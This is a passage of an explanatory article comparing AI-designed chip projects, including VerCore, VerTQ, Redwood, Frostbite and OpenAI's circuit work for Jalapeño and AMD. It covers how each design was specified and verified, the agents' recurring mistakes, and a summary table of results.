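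凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives OpenAI's figures for the changes. One new multiplier took up about 15 percent less area and produced its answer in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that its models reduced total logic gate area by about 13 percent in Jalapeño's vector units and 10 percent in its matrix units. Tests on the finished chips confirmed the improvements.

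These percentages leave out memory and the rest of the chip. If the gates in those units made up 40 percent of Jalapeño, for example, the whole chip would shrink by 4 or 5 percent. That would still be valuable because the chip is large and OpenAI plans to use many of them.

OpenAI's models also rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship graphics chip. The best result was a 14 percent improvement in a combined measure of power, performance and area. AMD has put some of the changes into designs it recently sent for manufacture. OpenAI says the work took less than five months, compared with the usual time of about a year. The gains on a block of AMD's next flagship CPU were below 10 percent.

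Engineers can check this kind of work against the old circuit, because the new one has to do the same job. With an equivalence checker, they can prove that two multipliers give the same answer for every pair of inputs. They need to take more care when the new multiplier finishes a cycle earlier, because the circuits around it must read the answer sooner, but they still know what the answer should be.

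### VerCore, from 219 words to a layout

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the startup Verkor's agent, also called Design Conductor, built a whole RISC-V core called VerCore, producing several versions in 12 hours, each with a finished layout. The agent's only instructions were a 219-word document. It specified the basic 32-bit RISC-V instructions plus multiplication, and a five-stage pipeline that starts at most one instruction per cycle, in program order. The targets were 1.6 GHz, an average of no more than 1.5 cycles per instruction, and the highest possible CoreMark score.

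These requirements settled most of the architecture. A core that starts one instruction at a time cannot average less than one cycle per instruction, so any two such cores that meet the 1.5-cycle limit differ in work per cycle by at most a factor of 1.5. The agent chose how to pass results between pipeline stages, how to build the multiplier and how early to work out where a branch leads. For branches, it took versions that lost one cycle and versions that lost two all the way to layout before choosing the one-cycle design.

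The agent began with a written proposal and reviewed it by tracing instructions through the pipeline cycle by cycle. It then wrote the RTL for each module and tested the modules separately. To test the whole core, it used Spike, an existing program that simulates RISC-V processors. Spike runs the same program as the core and lists, in order, every value that should go into a register. The first place where the core's values differ from Spike's list shows where to look for a bug.

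In one test, the third write should have gone to register 2, but the core wrote to register 5. The program had just jumped to a different address, and the core failed to discard the next instruction from the old path, which it had already fetched. Without Spike's list, the first sign of this bug might have been a wrong answer thousands of instructions later.

VerCore reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5 percent short of the target, with a CoreMark score of 3,261. CoreMark counts how many times per second a processor completes a fixed set of tasks. Divided by clock speed, VerCore's score is about 2.2 per megahertz. Ibex, the small open-source core that Oxford's researchers used to explain their proof, scores about 2.5 per megahertz in one common version. VerCore's good score therefore comes from its clock speed rather than from an unusual amount of work per cycle.

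VerCore's clock speed depends on favourable assumptions. The layout uses ASAP7, the research model of a 7-nanometre process, so no factory could make the chip from it directly. The layout also leaves out the caches. Verkor's instructions allowed the core's signals to leave 20 percent of the way into a cycle and assumed replies would arrive by 70 percent. This gives a cache half a cycle, about 0.34 nanoseconds, to respond. A slower cache would force Verkor to lower the clock speed or make the core wait for data.

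VerCore is also tiny, covering 0.0028 mm² without its caches. About 280 copies would fit in the area of one Frostbite quad, although the quad's area includes memory.

### Where Design Conductor went wrong

Krishna and colleagues list several recurring mistakes. The agent often made the circuits that pass results between stages too slow, and noticed only when the timing reports came back. Once, when a design missed its clock target, the agent tried to add pipeline stages before looking for a simpler cause. It sometimes treated Verilog as if its lines ran one after another, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster.

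The design tools exposed these mistakes, so they mainly caused delays. Omitting the limit on cycles per instruction from the agent's instructions was more serious, because the agent then sometimes built a much slower processor. It could still match Spike's list perfectly, because Spike checks only the answers, not how long they take. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced human architects would remain essential for guiding such systems.

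Some engineers argued that VerCore was an easy test because the models had probably been trained on open-source RISC-V cores. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a less familiar task for the next version of the agent. It designed VerTQ, an accelerator that compresses the data a language model keeps in memory while it generates text. VerTQ uses TurboQuant, a compression method Google announced in March 2026, and Verkor knew of no existing hardware for it. People supplied the research paper and a software version, and specified the required functions, target FPGA and clock speed. The agent worked out the architecture and completed the design, which has 5,129 arithmetic units, in about 80 hours.

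By the same argument, the agents are unlikely to have copied Frostbite. There are many open RISC-V cores but very few processors for interaction nets, so the agents would have had little RTL to copy, even if they took the general idea from papers.

VerTQ was harder to check than VerCore because its answers did not have to match the software exactly. The hardware rounds numbers differently to save area, so the agent had to determine whether each discrepancy came from rounding or a bug. At least one came from a bug in a circuit that approximated exponentials too crudely for some inputs. Verkor also had few simulation servers, so the agent could test a complete language model only on passages of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words.

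### Redwood

Two architects specified Redwood, Architect Labs' earlier accelerator, for robots and similar machines, which handle one request at a time and need quick answers. *Redwood* reports that the AI system generated the RTL and its checks, as well as a performance model, firmware and the small programs that do a language model's arithmetic on the chip.

*Redwood* also reports that there was "no human intervention below the specification". The architects could still change the specification, so people may have kept making design decisions after the first day. Any change they made after seeing test results would have added a human decision to the design, even if nobody edited the RTL.

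Redwood is stronger evidence than Frostbite in one important respect, because a small version already runs on real hardware. Peddie reports in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that Redwood Nano runs language models on an AMD FPGA. At 250 MHz, the FPGA completes 2.5 billion clock cycles in ten seconds. A detailed simulator running a thousand cycles a second would take about 29 days to do the same. Runs this long can expose rare bugs. Engineers can also run the same language model on a graphics chip and compare the answers.

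Redwood's performance as a custom chip is still an estimate. Architect Labs projects that it would have 1.75 times the throughput of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano at 1.9 times lower power, for 3.4 times the performance per watt. Peddie fairly calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The 3.4 figure can't be compared directly with Frostbite's 4.59 because the two designs do different jobs and Architect Labs measured them against different chips.

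Architect Labs also reports that a Qwen language model running on Redwood helped design the next version, and calls this an early step toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

### What Frostbite's agents were free to change

Frostbite's agents had to satisfy a set of test programs and a goal, but they chose the model of computation and the instruction set themselves. None of the other projects let an AI choose both. VerCore had to run RISC-V programs, Redwood had to implement its architects' specification, and AMD's new circuits had to fit into existing chips.

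This freedom can let agents eliminate overhead that they could only reduce in a narrower project. An agent that had to keep a conventional instruction set could make fetching and decoding more efficient, but the core would still need an instruction for every load and addition. Frostbite's agents could avoid much of this fetching and decoding by switching to interaction nets.

A 14 percent gain on an AMD block that expert engineers have already optimized may be harder to achieve than a much larger gain over a small general-purpose core, so the figures don't show that Frostbite's agents are far better designers than OpenAI's models. AMD's customers also get their gain without rewriting any software.

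An independent test, *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), gives some idea of how well agents handle this freedom. Agents attempted the same architecture tasks in three settings. In the first, they had a complete set of tools for testing designs, and they improved real designs across several simulators. In the second, they had the simulator's code but had to set up their own experiments, and many struggled to build useful ones. In the third, they had to judge designs before seeing any simulator results. The agents were not yet reliable in the second and third settings.

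The errors in the Frostbite agents' early Python models fit this pattern. ArchEval tested the agents available by July 2026, so newer ones may do better with less help.

### What the freedom costs

The biggest loss for Frostbite is not having a reference like Spike, the RISC-V simulator. A RISC-V core that runs one instruction at a time should write the same values to its registers in the same order as Spike, so engineers can compare every step. Frostbite has no single correct order to compare against, because an interaction net can run in many correct orders. For example, in unary, 2 + 3 takes three rewrites and 1 + 1 takes two. A machine that does one rewrite at a time can interleave the two sums in ten ways, all of which give the right answers.

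The IVM, the existing program for running Vine code, can still provide the final answer to compare with Frostbite's. If Frostbite uses the same node types and rules, the total number of rewrites should match too. A five-queens run that should take 3,183 rewrites but stops after 3,182 must contain an error. But neither check shows where the error happened.

Engineers could recover most of Spike's benefit by making the simulated chip record each rewrite. A reference program could then repeat the rewrites in the same order and check each one against the rules. If two rewrites happened at the same moment, the program could repeat them in either order. The program could be quite short, because Ivy has only seven kinds of rewrite.

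Confluence makes Frostbite's decimal arithmetic easier to check than VerTQ's was. Computers round decimal numbers after each operation, so adding a list of them in a different order can change the last digits. In an interaction net, the wires fix which numbers each operation combines, whatever order the tiles work in. If Frostbite and the reference use the same rounding rules, their answers should match exactly, and any difference is a bug.

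An established compiler also helps to locate faults. Verkor gave Design Conductor the standard RISC-V compiler, which other people had tested on a huge amount of software, so when a VerCore test failed, the new core was by far the most likely cause. Frostbite's agents were changing the compiler, the instruction set and the circuit design (RTL) during the same project, so a wrong answer could come from any of them. Running the compiled program on a software model of the chip first would narrow the search. If the answer was already wrong there, the fault would probably be outside the RTL.

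A new instruction set also starts without a public collection of tests. RISC-V has tests for individual instructions, and a core that passes them can then run Linux and thousands of other programs that its designers didn't write. Frostbite's developers need to write tests for their own instructions and translate ordinary programs into Vine.

The same problem affects comparisons of speed. CoreMark's rules don't allow testers to rewrite its main C code, so a score from a Vine translation would not be official. Frostbite therefore can't appear on the long public list of CoreMark scores, so Architect Labs' own comparisons matter more than they would for a RISC-V core.

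Agents can reduce some of these costs by producing proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, directing AI agents on evenings and weekends, took a design from an application to tapeout in five weeks. The agents worked with a program that checks mathematical proofs, and the paper states how thoroughly they verified each layer. The project began with a theorem from 1990, so the agents had a precise statement to prove. Interaction nets also have precise rules, which could give Frostbite's agents a similar starting point.

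The table lists the main projects in rough order of how much the AI decided:

| Project | What people supplied | What the AI chose | Main check | Time | Reported result | Chip made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, 2021 | A finished circuit | Positions of the large blocks | Measurements of the layout | Under 6 hours | Layouts as good as or better than people's, though others dispute this | Yes, in TPUs |
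| Agentic Architect, 2026 | A core, starting designs, a goal and limits | Prefetching, cache and branch mechanisms | Simulation, including unseen programs | A set number of rounds | Up to 6.7% faster than the best published designs tested | No |
| OpenAI's work on Jalapeño and AMD chips, 2025–26 | Existing designs | New versions of individual circuits | Tests on finished chips, for Jalapeño | Under 5 months for AMD's graphics chip | 10–13% less gate area in Jalapeño's compute units; up to 14% better AMD blocks | Yes, Jalapeño |
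| Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2023 | Examples of correct RISC-V behaviour | The circuit | Test examples, then a real chip | Under 5 hours | About as fast as an Intel i486 | Yes |
| VerCore, 2026 | 219 words and the RISC-V instruction set | Pipeline details, multiplier and layout | Comparison with Spike | 12 hours | 1.48 GHz, CoreMark 3,261 | No |
| VerTQ, 2026 | An algorithm, a software version and a target FPGA | The accelerator's architecture and circuits | Comparison with the software version | About 80 hours | 125 MHz in an FPGA layout | No |
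| Redwood, 2026 | A specification by two architects | Everything below the specification | Tests, formal proofs and FPGA runs | Under 2 weeks | Projected 3.4 times the performance per watt of a Jetson | No, but a small version runs on an FPGA |
| Frostbite, 2026 | 25 test programs and a goal | Model of computation, instruction set, architecture and circuits | Simulation; Architect Labs also reports verification by AI | Not published | Estimated 4.59 times the performance per watt of a small core | No |
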